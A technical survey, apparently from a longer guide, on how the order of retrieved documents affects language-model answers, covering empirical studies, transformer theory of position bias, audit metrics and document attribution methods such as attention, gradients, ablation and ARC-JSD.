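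Hutter and colleagues found strong position effects among search results, while Cuconasu and colleagues found almost none, but the two teams measured different things. Hutter and colleagues knew which document was gold and moved it on purpose, so every move to a favoured slot favoured the right answer. Cuconasu and colleagues rearranged whole lists by search rank, so a favoured slot could receive a right or a wrong passage. A model can therefore show a large position effect in the first experiment and little change in average accuracy in the second.

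Hutter and colleagues also examined attention in TinyLlama and Llama-2-7B, using 600 examples for each test. They averaged the weights over all generated tokens and all attention heads in a layer, then recorded which document received the most. When the gold document was placed among random documents, TinyLlama's middle layer gave it the most attention if the answer was correct, regardless of its position. If the answer was wrong, the first document received the most. This pattern could explain TinyLlama's primacy bias, but other results fit that explanation less well. In the same test, Llama-2-7B gave the gold document the most attention whether its answer was right or wrong. With hard distractors, TinyLlama gave high attention to the last document, although its accuracy showed only primacy. An auditor who relied on those attention weights could infer a recency effect that the answers did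 not show. The researchers warn against treating attention as the cause of positional bias.

### How the share of the context window changes the profile

Prompt length matters too, but models differ greatly in how much text they accept. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) therefore measured length as a share of the context window, the longest input a model can take. For example, a 4,000-token prompt fills half of an 8,000-token window but only 3% of a 128,000-token one.

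They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained a short relevant text at the beginning, middle or end, with irrelevant text around it to fill 6% to 100% of the window. Some questions required the model only to find a stated fact, and others required it to combine two or more. They measured primacy and recency in the same way as Behera and colleagues.

The U shape appeared in all six models when the prompt filled up to about half the context window. In longer prompts, accuracy at the end held up but accuracy at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, so accuracy rose from start to finish. A check with 100 factual questions and real Wikipedia pages gave the same pattern. The researchers chose questions that models could answer with the right page but not without it, so memory is unlikely to explain the result.

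Most of the position effect on the reasoning questions seems to come from models failing to find the relevant facts. When a model correctly answered a question about one of the facts it needed, its accuracy on the matching reasoning question varied much less with position, and for Mistral-Small-24B it hardly varied at all.

These findings may explain why some experiments with very long prompts found no U shape. But the halfway point is an average over six models, and McKinnon's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash don't fit it. The findings are also less relevant to short search prompts, because five passages of 256 tokens fill 1% of a 128,000-token window, well below the smallest share that Veseli and colleagues tested. They matter more for a system that puts hundreds of pages in the prompt, where an auditor can't assume that the primacy measured in a short prompt still holds.

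### A document's own slot and the order of its neighbours

The Olympics answer changed although the gold passage stayed in slot 2, so it helps to distinguish slot effects from neighbour effects. A slot effect is the model position effect, a change in the model's reliance on a document caused by moving that document. A neighbour effect is a change in reliance on a document that stays in its slot while other documents change places. The same swap can produce both, because moving a hard distractor can change how much the model relies on the distractor and may also change how much it relies on the gold document.

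*Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied neighbour effects by fixing the gold document in one slot and rearranging the other four, in prompts under 1,000 tokens long. The paper reports how often reordering led Llama-3-8B to a wrong answer on 1,000 questions. The rate was 50.8% with the gold document in slot 1, 71.4% in slot 2 and 85.5% in slot 4. The rise reflects a slot effect, while the errors with the gold document fixed in slot 1 point to a neighbour effect.

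The researchers define the 50.8% as the proportion of reorderings that "produce" a wrong answer. This doesn't make clear how they treated questions that the model gets wrong in every order, so we can't read the figure as the share of answers that reordering changed. They also have stronger evidence for neighbour effects. When they ran the model on all 120 orders of five documents, it gave several different answers to some questions, and its internal states in later layers formed separate groups that matched those answers.

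When the gold document is first, a decoder-only model processes it identically in all 24 orders of the other four documents because of the causal mask. Any neighbour effect must therefore arise when the model processes the later documents or writes the answer. The effect doesn't require misleading neighbours. The experiments in *Rank4Gen* (2026) included prompts in which every document was relevant, and accuracy still varied substantially with the choice of documents and their order.

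The usual test, which moves the gold document, can't fully separate the effect of its slot from the effect of its neighbours, because the move also displaces other documents. To isolate the neighbour effect, an investigator can keep the gold document in place and shuffle the rest. Repeating this for different gold slots and comparing the averages gives a cleaner estimate of the slot effect. If a document's attribution score changes when its neighbours move, the attribution method may be unstable, or the model's reliance on the document may have changed.

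Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reduced the instability by training the model. They ran it on every order of the documents, grouped the internal states, and generated one answer from each group. They then trained the model to prefer correct answers over its most common wrong ones, and to say it didn't know when no document held the answer. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy over three question collections and two retrievers rose from 45.7% to 52.3%, and the error rate with the gold document in slot 1 fell from 50.8% to 28.3%. Part of the gain came from ordinary preference training, which alone raised accuracy on one collection from 40.8% to 44.8%, compared with 48.1% for the full method. Order still affected many answers after training.

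### What to record when auditing a working system

Average accuracy alone may not show any of these changes. Suppose an auditor runs 100 questions through a system twice, first with the documents in search order and then in reverse.

| Search order | Reversed order | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | 20 |

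Accuracy is 70% in both orders, so average accuracy would show no order effect, even though 20 of the 100 answers changed. McNemar's test would find no difference either, because the ten losses balance the ten gains. The answer-change rate, the share of questions whose answer changes when the same documents appear in a different order, is 20%. This rate is more useful to someone investigating one particular answer. It should include changes from one wrong answer to another. If five of the 20 questions answered incorrectly in both orders had received a different wrong answer in reverse order, the rate would be 25% with accuracy still at 70%.

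The same separation between a flat position profile and stable answers appears in real data. In a multiple-choice experiment, *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports that a Llama model changed its answer on 54.7% of questions when the options changed places. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, a measure of unevenness across option positions fell from 5.56 to 0.81, but the model still changed its answer on 53.3% of questions.

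In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) measured how often reordering the evidence changed the answers of 18 models that accept text and images. They tried six orders per question and counted a question as changed if any two answers differed. Reordering whole retrieved documents changed 8% of questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 26% for ChatGPT 5.5. Recent models are therefore still sensitive to order, but these rates need two qualifications.

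Some answers would have changed without any reordering. On medical questions with retrieved passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer changed for 20% of questions across six orders and for 11% across six runs in the same order. The 9-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of order than the full 20%. The researchers' main same-order control did not cover whole documents, so an unknown part of the 8%, 11% and 26% may be random variation.

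The rate also depends on how many orders the investigator tries. Suppose a model gives the same answer in five orders and a different one in the sixth. Paruchuri and colleagues would count the question as changed, but only 5 of the 15 possible pairs of orders disagree. Adding orders can raise but never lower a rate that counts any change, while the average disagreement between pairs does not tend to rise as orders are added. An audit should state which rate it uses and how many orders it tried.

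For each question, the auditor should save the search ranking, every document order tried, and the full answer and its correctness in each order. With the full answers, the auditor can check that "1932" and "it opened in 1932" count as the same answer. The orders tested should include the original search order, because it produced the answer the user saw. Repeated runs in that order show how stable the answer is without reordering, and the share of reorderings that preserve the answer shows how much it depended on the retriever's ranking. Averaging over orders loses this information unless the auditor also keeps the individual results.

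## Why position changes a document's influence inside a transformer

A document can influence an answer only if information from its tokens reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. The paths this information can take depend on the document's position, even in a network with random weights. Researchers disagree about how much of a trained model's position effect comes from these paths and how much from training.

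### How the causal mask favours early tokens

An untrained network has not learned to weight some tokens more than others, so we can assume that each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. For a prompt of four tokens, these weights form a 4 × 4 matrix M. Row i has 1/i in its first i places and zeros in the rest, because the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens.

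| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Weight on token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The prediction depends on the last row, where each of the four tokens has a share of 0.25 after one layer. In the second layer, token 4 again averages all four tokens, but each is now a mixture. Token 1 makes up all of the first mixture, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.521. Token 4 appears only in the fourth mixture, so its share is (1/4) / 4 = 0.063. The last row of M² is 0.521, 0.271, 0.146, 0.063. This primacy arises without any difference in content between the tokens.

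A third layer raises the first token's share to 0.720. Xinyi Wu and colleagues prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, while every other token's share shrinks exponentially towards zero. The proof also covers unequal attention, provided the weight matrices are bounded, because softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, never returns exactly zero. Every token therefore gives the first one some weight in every layer. Since the first token can attend only to itself, it keeps the weight it has already received.

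Changing the mask alters this result but doesn't remove it. If each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, the collapse onto the first token is slower. If every token can attend to all of an opening block, the weight ends up spread over that block.

Text near the end of a prompt affects the output of trained models, so they do not collapse in this way. Wu and colleagues called this mismatch an open problem.

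### How residual connections preserve the end of the prompt

The calculation so far omits the residual connection, which adds a layer's attention output to the token's existing representation instead of replacing it. A simple way to include it is to carry over half of each representation unchanged and take the other half from attention. The matrix for one layer is then N = 0.5 I + 0.5 M, where I is the identity matrix.

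The last row of N² is 0.255, 0.193, 0.161, 0.391, which is a U-shape. Token 4 now has the largest share, and 0.25 of its 0.391 comes from information that skipped attention in both layers (0.5 × 0.5). The next table adds more layers.

| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, 2 layers | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Attention only, 3 layers | 0.720 | 0.200 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
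| With residual connections, 2 layers | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| With residual connections, 3 layers | 0.379 | 0.220 | 0.156 | 0.244 |
| With residual connections, 5 layers | 0.588 | 0.208 | 0.109 | 0.095 |

By the fifth layer the U-shape is gone, and the shares fall steadily from the first token to the last. A residual connection therefore delays the drift towards the start but doesn't stop it if attention supplies half of every layer's output.

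Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives exact formulas for any number of tokens and layers. With attention alone, the share of token j in a prompt of L tokens after H layers is

C(L−1, j−1) × Σ (−1)^(m−j) × C(L−j, m−j) / m^H, summed over m from j to L,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the first of four tokens after two layers, this gives 1 − 3/4 + 3/9 − 1/16 = 0.521, as before.

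For long prompts the formula becomes simpler. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length, and measure its share relative to an even division, so that 1 means an equal share. With attention alone, the share is (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!, which grows without limit near the start. With residual connections, and with α as the fraction that attention supplies in each layer, the last token keeps an extra share of (1−α)^H. The rest of the prompt follows

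Σ C(H, r) × α^r × (1−α)^(H−r) × (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r−1)!, summed over r from 1 to H.

Each term covers the routes that pass through attention in exactly r of the H layers and skip it in the others.

Chowdhury points to the factorial in the denominator and calls the middle of the prompt a "dead zone". This description fits a network without residual connections much better than one with them. For a 24-layer network, the first formula, which omits residual connections, gives the midpoint about 8 × 10⁻²⁷ of an even share. The second formula, which includes them, gives about 10⁻⁴ when α = 0.5. (Both figures are calculated from the formulas and are not in the paper.) The middle's influence is still weak in the second case, but paths that skip some layers keep it from nearly vanishing.

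In the second formula, every term falls or stays level as x approaches 1, so the share declines until the second-to-last token and then jumps at the last one. The last token of a document prompt usually belongs to the question or the chat formatting, so equal attention plus residual connections would leave the last document with less influence than any other. However, several models in the moved-gold-document tests did best with the answer in the last slot. Something else must extend the last token's advantage to the whole last document, probably position encodings and training.

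### Untrained networks and position encodings

Chowdhury tested the formulas on a 24-layer network with the Qwen2-0.5B architecture and random weights, using prompts of 2,048 tokens. A gradient-based score measured each input token's influence on the output at the last token. The predicted and measured influence of the positions had a rank correlation of 0.99, and the strongest position had about 100 times the influence of the weakest. Influence also followed a U-shape across positions in untrained GPT-2 networks with 12 and 24 layers.

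Researchers have often blamed models' weak use of documents in the middle of a prompt on position encodings. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's representation. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Most current open models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key vector by an angle proportional to its token's position. The dot product of these two vectors gives the attention score, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are.

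According to Chowdhury, RoPE has no effect on the average attention pattern before training. Untrained queries and keys are random vectors with no preferred direction. Rotating them leaves them just as random, so the expected attention is equal at every distance. Consistent with this, removing RoPE from the untrained Qwen2 left the influence profile almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.99).

The argument stops applying once training gives the queries and keys preferred directions, because a rotation then changes their product systematically. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, the encodings' bias toward nearby tokens acts within each attention layer, while the mask's bias toward early tokens builds up across layers. Chowdhury's result shows that a U-shape can exist without RoPE, but not how much RoPE contributes to the profile of a trained model.

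### Why trained models do not collapse onto the first token

In the five-layer example, the U-shape disappeared because attention supplied half of every layer's output. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured the actual fraction in trained models. For each layer they compared the size of a representation before attention, the size of the attention output, and the size of their sum. Attention's fraction is

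λ = (size of sum + size of attention output − size before) / (2 × size of sum).

Attention's fraction is its Shapley value with two contributors, divided by the total. For example, if a representation has size 10, attention adds a vector of size 2, and the sum has size 11, then attention's fraction is 3/22, or about 0.14.

Even a small contribution from attention in each layer compounds over many layers. If attention supplied 10% of the last token's representation in each of 24 layers, about 8% of the token's original information would skip attention altogether (0.9²⁴). If attention supplied 50%, only about 0.000006% would.

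Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that three forces shape the profile in a network with a limited number of layers.

- The causal mask moves influence towards the start of the prompt with every additional layer.
- Residual connections hold influence near the end, and they hold more of it there when attention's fraction is smaller.
- Position encodings that favour nearby tokens move influence towards the end.

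The proofs assume that a later token never gives more total weight to the opening stretch of a prompt than an earlier token does. In the trained models the researchers checked, this assumption failed in at most one in a million comparisons with ALiBi and about 0.4% with RoPE, and nearly all the violations were tiny. ALiBi's penalty always favours nearer tokens, so it matches the third force by design. RoPE has no such fixed penalty, so whether it favours nearer or more distant tokens depends on the trained weights.

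They also find that in an infinitely deep network, if attention's fractions add up to an infinite total over all layers, all influence collapses onto the first token, as in Wu and colleagues' theorem. If the total is finite, later tokens keep some influence. A constant fraction always gives an infinite total, so Chowdhury's model would also collapse at infinite depth. Real models have a few dozen layers, so this result doesn't determine what happens in them, but it shows that collapse depends on total attention, not depth alone.

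To test the theory, the researchers predicted influence profiles for ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters and compared them with gradient measurements on three text collections. They scored each prediction by its Wasserstein distance from the measured profile. This is the average distance that influence would have to move along the prompt to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length. The mean score over the 30 combinations of model and collection was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with a fixed half-and-half mixture, and 0.09 with the measured fractions. An error of 0.09 is about 23 tokens in their 256-token prompts. The table shows five of the models on one collection.

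| Model | Encoding | Attention only | Fixed half | Measured fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | ALiBi | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| MPT-30B | ALiBi | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| BLOOM-176B | ALiBi | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | RoPE | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | RoPE | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

The advantage over the half-and-half mixture is less consistent in longer prompts. At 2,048 tokens, the distance for Qwen3-8B was 0.04 with measured fractions and 0.60 with fixed ones, but for the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM the distances were 0.14 and 0.15.

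Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, so the researchers repeated the 256-token test with a form of ablation, setting one token's input vector to zero and recording the change in the predicted word's score. The average distance from the theory was 0.10, close to the gradient result. They also multiplied the attention output in six models by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted how influence would shift at each end of the prompt. All 24 predictions had the right direction, though four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. In BLOOM-7B1, for example, weakening attention lowered the influence of the first tenth of the prompt by 0.74 percentage points, less than the predicted 1.21.

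These tests are good evidence that the theory describes how influence flows through trained models, but weaker evidence that architecture is the cause. The residual fractions come from trained weights in every case, and Chowdhury objects that such measurements cannot separate the network's design from what it learned. For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores and kept only the mask and the distance penalty, so the close match there depends less on learned behaviour. They couldn't do this for RoPE, which acts only through the content vectors, so they used average attention contributions from the trained models instead.

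### Position profiles layer by layer

If a positional profile comes from the model and not from the input, it should be the same across different texts. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, tested this in GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so that every word they scored appeared once in each of the ten positions. For each layer, they used a gradient-based method to estimate how much the representation at each position contributed to predicting the next word.

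The profiles hardly differed between eight texts, which included spoken stories, Wikipedia articles and scientific abstracts. They also stayed much the same when the researchers shuffled the words of one story. The correlation between profiles exceeded 0.99 in every model. That figure slightly overstates their similarity, because a single large peak at the end of every profile can produce a high correlation even if the smaller values elsewhere differ. Shuffling the words does not change the trained weights, so the result separates the effect of position from that of the input's meaning, but not the effect of architecture from that of training.

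Recency bias grew steadily from layer to layer. In the early layers, the last two of the ten positions held about 30–40% of the importance, when an even split would have given them 20%. In the final layer, the last position held nearly all of it. Primacy bias was weaker, peaked in the early layers and varied by model. In Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, the first two positions held more than 25% at their peak, while Phi-2 showed little primacy bias in any layer. With 50-word windows, the middle positions lost more importance.

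Growing recency is compatible with the finding that depth favours early tokens, because the two studies measured different things. Rahimi and colleagues scored the representation at each position in a given layer, while Wu and colleagues traced influence back to the original input tokens. By the later layers, attention has copied information from early tokens into the last position, the only one used for the final prediction. An early document can therefore strongly influence the answer even though its own positions matter little in the final layers.

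The effect also differed by type of word. Function words such as "the" and "of" had more of their importance at recent positions, while nouns, verbs and other content words had more of theirs at early ones. Moving a document may therefore change the influence of its names and dates more or less than that of its other words.

### What training adds

On 200 texts, Chowdhury found a broad U-shape across positions in both the random network and the fully trained Qwen2-0.5B. Training raised the ratio between the strongest and weakest positions from about 100 to about 1,000. It also widened the recency effect from the last token to the final 10–15% of the prompt, which is enough to favour a document at the end.

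Chowdhury also tested prompts closer to those of a search system, made by joining 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators. The trained model's influence profile spiked sharply where one document ended and the next began. Chowdhury argues that each stretch between two boundaries has its own smaller U-shape, for the same mathematical reason as the whole prompt. However, the untrained network's curve ran smoothly across the boundaries, so the mask and residual connections can't produce these smaller U-shapes on their own. The network first has to learn to detect where documents begin. If the pattern holds in other models, a date in the middle of a document would have less influence than one near its edge, wherever the document appears in the prompt.

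To save computation, Chowdhury computed these gradients for the sum of the scores of all the words in the vocabulary. The positions that most affect this sum may not be the ones that most affect the correct answer. This limitation matters more for the trained model, because the random network treats words much alike and a trained one doesn't.

Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training leaves the middle at a disadvantage. One reason may be that the gradients that adjust the network are weakest for middle positions, so the network learns to use those positions more slowly. Training on long texts can reduce the problem. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracks the Hunyuan-A13B model through such additional training. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model at first gave the correct answer an especially low probability when the relevant text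 lay 30–80% of the way through. This weakness shrank substantially as training continued.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) present the strongest challenge to a purely architectural explanation in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and another was to repeat only the last few nouns, up to seven.

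Models that learned to repeat the whole list did so almost perfectly, whatever a noun's position, though they usually began with the first nouns. Models that learned to repeat the last few showed recency. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their recall of the whole list became U-shaped. The Llama network still recalled nearly everything but now began from both ends of the list. The main patterns also appeared when the task was to fill in missing parts of a sequence, which is closer to how language models train.

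The same architecture therefore produced a flat, a rising or a U-shaped accuracy profile depending on what it had to learn. Salvatore and colleagues propose that ordinary text involves a similar mix of tasks, since some predictions need recent words and others need information from anywhere in the text. They didn't measure how common each kind of prediction is in real training text, so their experiment shows that such a mix can cause a U-shape but not that it caused the U-shape in any commercial model.

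Their results also suggest that architecture may matter. They trained two other kinds of network to repeat the whole list. A recurrent network, which reads tokens strictly in order, recalled early nouns best, while T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions, recalled nouns about equally well at every position. This suggests that the causal mask contributes to the primacy effect, but T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect. They also disrupted the attention sinks, the early tokens that attract very large attention weights. This removed the primacy effect and made the models worse at repeating whole lists, but it didn't affect their recall of the last few nouns. The sinks seem to help the models retrieve distant items as well as biasing them towards the start.

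The two explanations are compatible. The mask and residual connections determine which positions are easy to use at the start of training, and the training task determines how much the model gains by using the others. On this account, two models with the same architecture could have quite different position profiles, and further training could change an existing model's profile.

### Why these theories do not predict accuracy

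Chowdhury predicts gradient influence, as do Herasimchyk and colleagues, but the moved-gold-document tests measure accuracy. Both papers acknowledge this difference, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work. Influence in the trained Qwen2-0.5B varied about 1,000-fold between positions, far more than accuracy varied in those tests. One reason is that trained attention can pick out a relevant document at any position, and an average over many ordinary texts hides this. The theories also treat all content alike, although a favoured position can help a hard distractor as easily as a gold document.

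Influence isn't always U-shaped across positions. Huan and Yuan (2026) give simple counterexamples in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. A network can have a causal mask but no primacy if its attention layers pass on no information. It can also have residual connections but no recency if its output depends equally on every position, because a residual connection preserves an existing preference for the end but doesn't create one.

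Influence through attention and through residual connections can also cancel each other out. Suppose the residual routes contribute 1, 0.5 and 1 at the start, middle and end of a prompt, and the attention routes contribute −1, 0.5 and −1. The magnitudes are U-shaped in both sets, but the sums are 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle has any net influence.

Herasimchyk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a three-token example. The last token gives 98% of its attention to the second token, which gives 99% to itself. With a moderate total amount of attention, the three tokens have shares of about 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14. The example satisfies the assumptions behind all their results on the causal mask and residual connections, so the effects of both can be present without producing a U-shape.

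Huan and Yuan prove that a U-shape follows under stronger conditions. The attention routes from the start of the prompt and the residual routes from the end must each be stronger than everything that reaches the output from the middle, with an allowance for cancellation. Recency also requires the output to depend mainly on the end of the prompt. A model answering a question meets this requirement because it predicts each word from the most recent token. Ordinary training doesn't meet it in the same way, because the training loss counts predictions at all positions equally.

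A small simulation used 48 positions and an output that depended mostly on the last one. Average influence was 3.23 in the first fifth of the sequence, 0.14 in the middle three fifths and 1.35 in the last fifth, where 1 is an even share. Whether a particular language model meets the conditions for attention and cancellation has to be measured. A theoretical U-shape is therefore a poor correction for attribution scores, because subtracting it could remove real influence or correct for a bias the model doesn't have.

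## How document position enters each attribution method

Theory can't provide a correction for position, so readers need to know how a method computes its attribution scores. Most methods start from an answer y that the model has already written and use p(y | prompt), the probability that the model would write y after a given prompt. A forward pass, which is one run of the network over the prompt and answer together, gives the probability of each answer token. Multiplying these probabilities gives p(y | prompt).

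Because the model might write a different answer when the prompt changes, Randl and colleagues keep the original answer and compute how probable each of its tokens is under the changed prompt. An investigator can also score only the words of interest. In "The bridge opened in 1932", this could mean computing the probability of "1932" given the prompt and the four words before it. But earlier words in the answer can make the date easy to predict. If the answer began "Like many bridges of 1932, it opened in", the date would stay probable with every document removed, and all the documents would score close to zero.

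### Attention weights

In each attention head, answer token j gives prompt token i a weight a(i, j). The usual score for a document D is

score(D) = Σ a(i, j), summed over the tokens i in D and averaged over all layers, heads and answer tokens j.

Summing the attention weights on each document's tokens favours long documents. The score takes almost no extra computation if the software has stored the weights, but some fast implementations don't store them. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) recomputed the attention weights they needed from Llama-3.1-8B in less than half the time of a forward pass.

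Position enters partly through the attention that models concentrate on the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in a typical Llama 405B prompt goes to the special token that marks the start. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces this to the causal mask. Attention never changes the first token, so models can learn to use it as a stable place for surplus attention.

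A token with a large weight can still contribute little, because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector computed from that token before adding up the results. In one Gemma 7B head that Barbero and colleagues examined, the start token had the smallest value vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the start token has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of size 0.1, while the date has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of size 2. The start token then contributes 0.08 and the date contributes 0.4. Leaving the start token out of the scores removes its share, but other tokens can have the same mismatch between weight and contribution.

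Position also affects attention scores because attention mixes information between documents. By the middle layers, the tokens of the engineer's report in the bridge prompt may contain information from the newspaper article, so an answer token that attends to the report may be drawing on the article. The causal mask lets information flow only from earlier documents to later ones, so attention scores can attribute an earlier document's content to a later one, but not the reverse.

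Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry's method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient instead of averaging them all. To learn the coefficients, it removes random parts of 2,000 training prompts, 32 times each, and fits the attention weights to the resulting changes in the answer's probability. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. AT2 performed about as well as methods that repeat the ablations for every answer, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did badly. A coefficient near zero can remove the influence of a head that mostly attends to the first token. However, each coefficient is the same at every position, so if a head that finds answers also attends more to early text, the scores would be biased towards early text too.

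### Gradients and integrated gradients

A simple gradient score is

score(D) = Σ ‖∂ log p(y | prompt) / ∂e_i‖₁, summed over the tokens i in D.

Here e_i is the embedding of token i, the list of numbers that represents it at the network's input, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The calculation takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass works from the output back to the input and needs more time and memory than the forward pass.

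The gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a token, which can differ greatly from how it responds to removing the document. If the model gives "1932" a probability near 1, small changes to the article may have no effect, even though removing it would make the answer improbable. The gradient also depends on every path from the token to the answer, so the scores reflect the document's position as well as its content.

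Integrated gradients reduce the problem of near-certain answers by starting from an uninformative baseline input, x⁰, and moving towards the real input, x, in small steps:

IG_i = (x_i − x⁰_i) · ∫ ∂F(x⁰ + t(x − x⁰)) / ∂x_i dt, for t from 0 to 1.

F is the output to explain, such as log p(y | prompt), and the token scores sum to F(x) − F(x⁰). Each step needs one forward and one backward pass.

The baseline determines whether a token gets credit for its position. Some models add a position vector p_i to the word vector w_i. With a baseline of zeros, the difference x_i − x⁰_i is w_i + p_i, so the token's score includes its position vector. Randl and colleagues explained their retriever using integrated gradients with a baseline that replaces each ordinary token with the model's "unknown" token at the same position. They chose this baseline because it clearly outperformed the others they tested.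 If u is the vector for the unknown token, the difference becomes w_i − u and the position vector cancels. In models with rotary encoding, the embeddings contain no position vector, so a baseline of zeros does not cause this problem.

Neither baseline removes the model's own position effect, because every document stays in the same position throughout the calculation. This is an advantage for an auditor who wants to know what the model relied on in this prompt.

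### Ablation and the gap it leaves

For a single token or a whole document, the ablation score is

score(i) = p(y | full prompt) − p(y | prompt without i).

Many researchers use log p instead of p. For 20 documents of 100 tokens each, token ablation needs 2,000 extra forward passes, while leaving out one document at a time needs 20. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to reduce this computation, including running the ablations on a smaller proxy model to estimate the larger model's scores. Smaller proxy models gave less faithful scores. They may also add their own position effects, since document position can affect models of different sizes in the same family differently.

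"Without i" can mean two things. Deleting a document moves every later one up a slot, so the measured change mixes the lost content with the changed places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bridge model gives "1932" a probability of 0.80 with all three documents. If the investigator blanks out the newspaper article and leaves the report in slot 3, the probability is 0.50. If the investigator deletes the article, the report moves to slot 2, where the model uses it more, and the probability is 0.65. The score under deletion then has two parts:

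0.80 − 0.65 = (0.80 − 0.50) + (0.50 − 0.65) = 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15.

The article's content contributed 0.30 in this prompt, but deletion measured only half of that because it moved the report from slot 3 to slot 2, where the model used it more. If the model had used the report less in slot 2, deletion would have overstated the article's effect.

Deleting a document can shift the others, and how much they shift depends on the deleted document's slot, so deletion can create a method artefact. Deleting the first of 20 documents moves the other 19 to new slots, while deleting the last moves none. Distances to the question change in the opposite way when the question comes at the end, because deleting a document brings all the earlier ones closer to the question but leaves the later ones as far away as before. A model that encodes relative distance may respond to both changes.

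Replacing a removed document with a placeholder of the same token length keeps the other documents in position but may itself disturb the model. A hundred copies of a neutral token don't resemble ordinary text, and Sun and colleagues point out that inputs unlike the training data can produce artefacts. An unrelated passage looks normal but acts as a distractor. AT2's training uses an attention mask that blocks attention to the removed tokens in every layer and head. This also preserves the other documents' positions, provided that the software doesn't renumber the remaining tokens.

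An investigator who blanks out the first document should leave the start token in place. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from Gemma 7B's input, attention became more diffuse and the effect of changing one word spread much further through the network. It also helps to repeat the measurement with a different kind of placeholder, because a substantial change in the scores shows that they depend on the filler as well as on the missing document.

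### ARC-JSD

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also remove one piece of text at a time, but they measure the effect on the model's whole next-token distribution. Their method, ARC-JSD, gives sentence c the score

score(c) = Σ JSD(P_j ‖ Q_j), summed over the answer tokens j.

P_j is the distribution over tokens at answer position j with the full prompt, and Q_j is the distribution with sentence c deleted. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ KL(P_j ‖ M_j) + ½ KL(Q_j ‖ M_j), where M_j is the average of P_j and Q_j, and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log(P / M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. JSD is zero when the two distributions are the same and reaches its maximum, log 2, when no token has nonzero probability under both.

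Because the divergence is never negative, the score doesn't show the direction of a change. Suppose only two answers are possible. Deleting a sentence that supports the answer lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.6, and deleting a hard distractor raises it from 0.6 to 0.9. Both sentences score 0.063, whereas ordinary ablation would give them scores with opposite signs.

ARC-JSD deletes sentences, which changes the positions of other sentences. Deleting a sentence the model doesn't use can therefore still change the output, and the method counts any such change as influence. Because the scores are never negative, changes in opposite directions can't cancel when an investigator averages the scores over many prompts, as they could with ordinary ablation.

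The method needs one extra pass per sentence. Li, Chen and colleagues report up to a threefold speedup over earlier methods, but the advantage depends on the prompt. One of their test collections averages about 94 sentences per prompt. ARC-JSD would process around 8,700 sentences to explain one answer there (94 passes of 93 sentences). ContextCite, which deletes half the sentences on average, would process about 1,500 with 32 passes or 12,000 with 256. (These counts are not from the paper, whose own cost formula for ContextCite leaves out the length of the prompt.)

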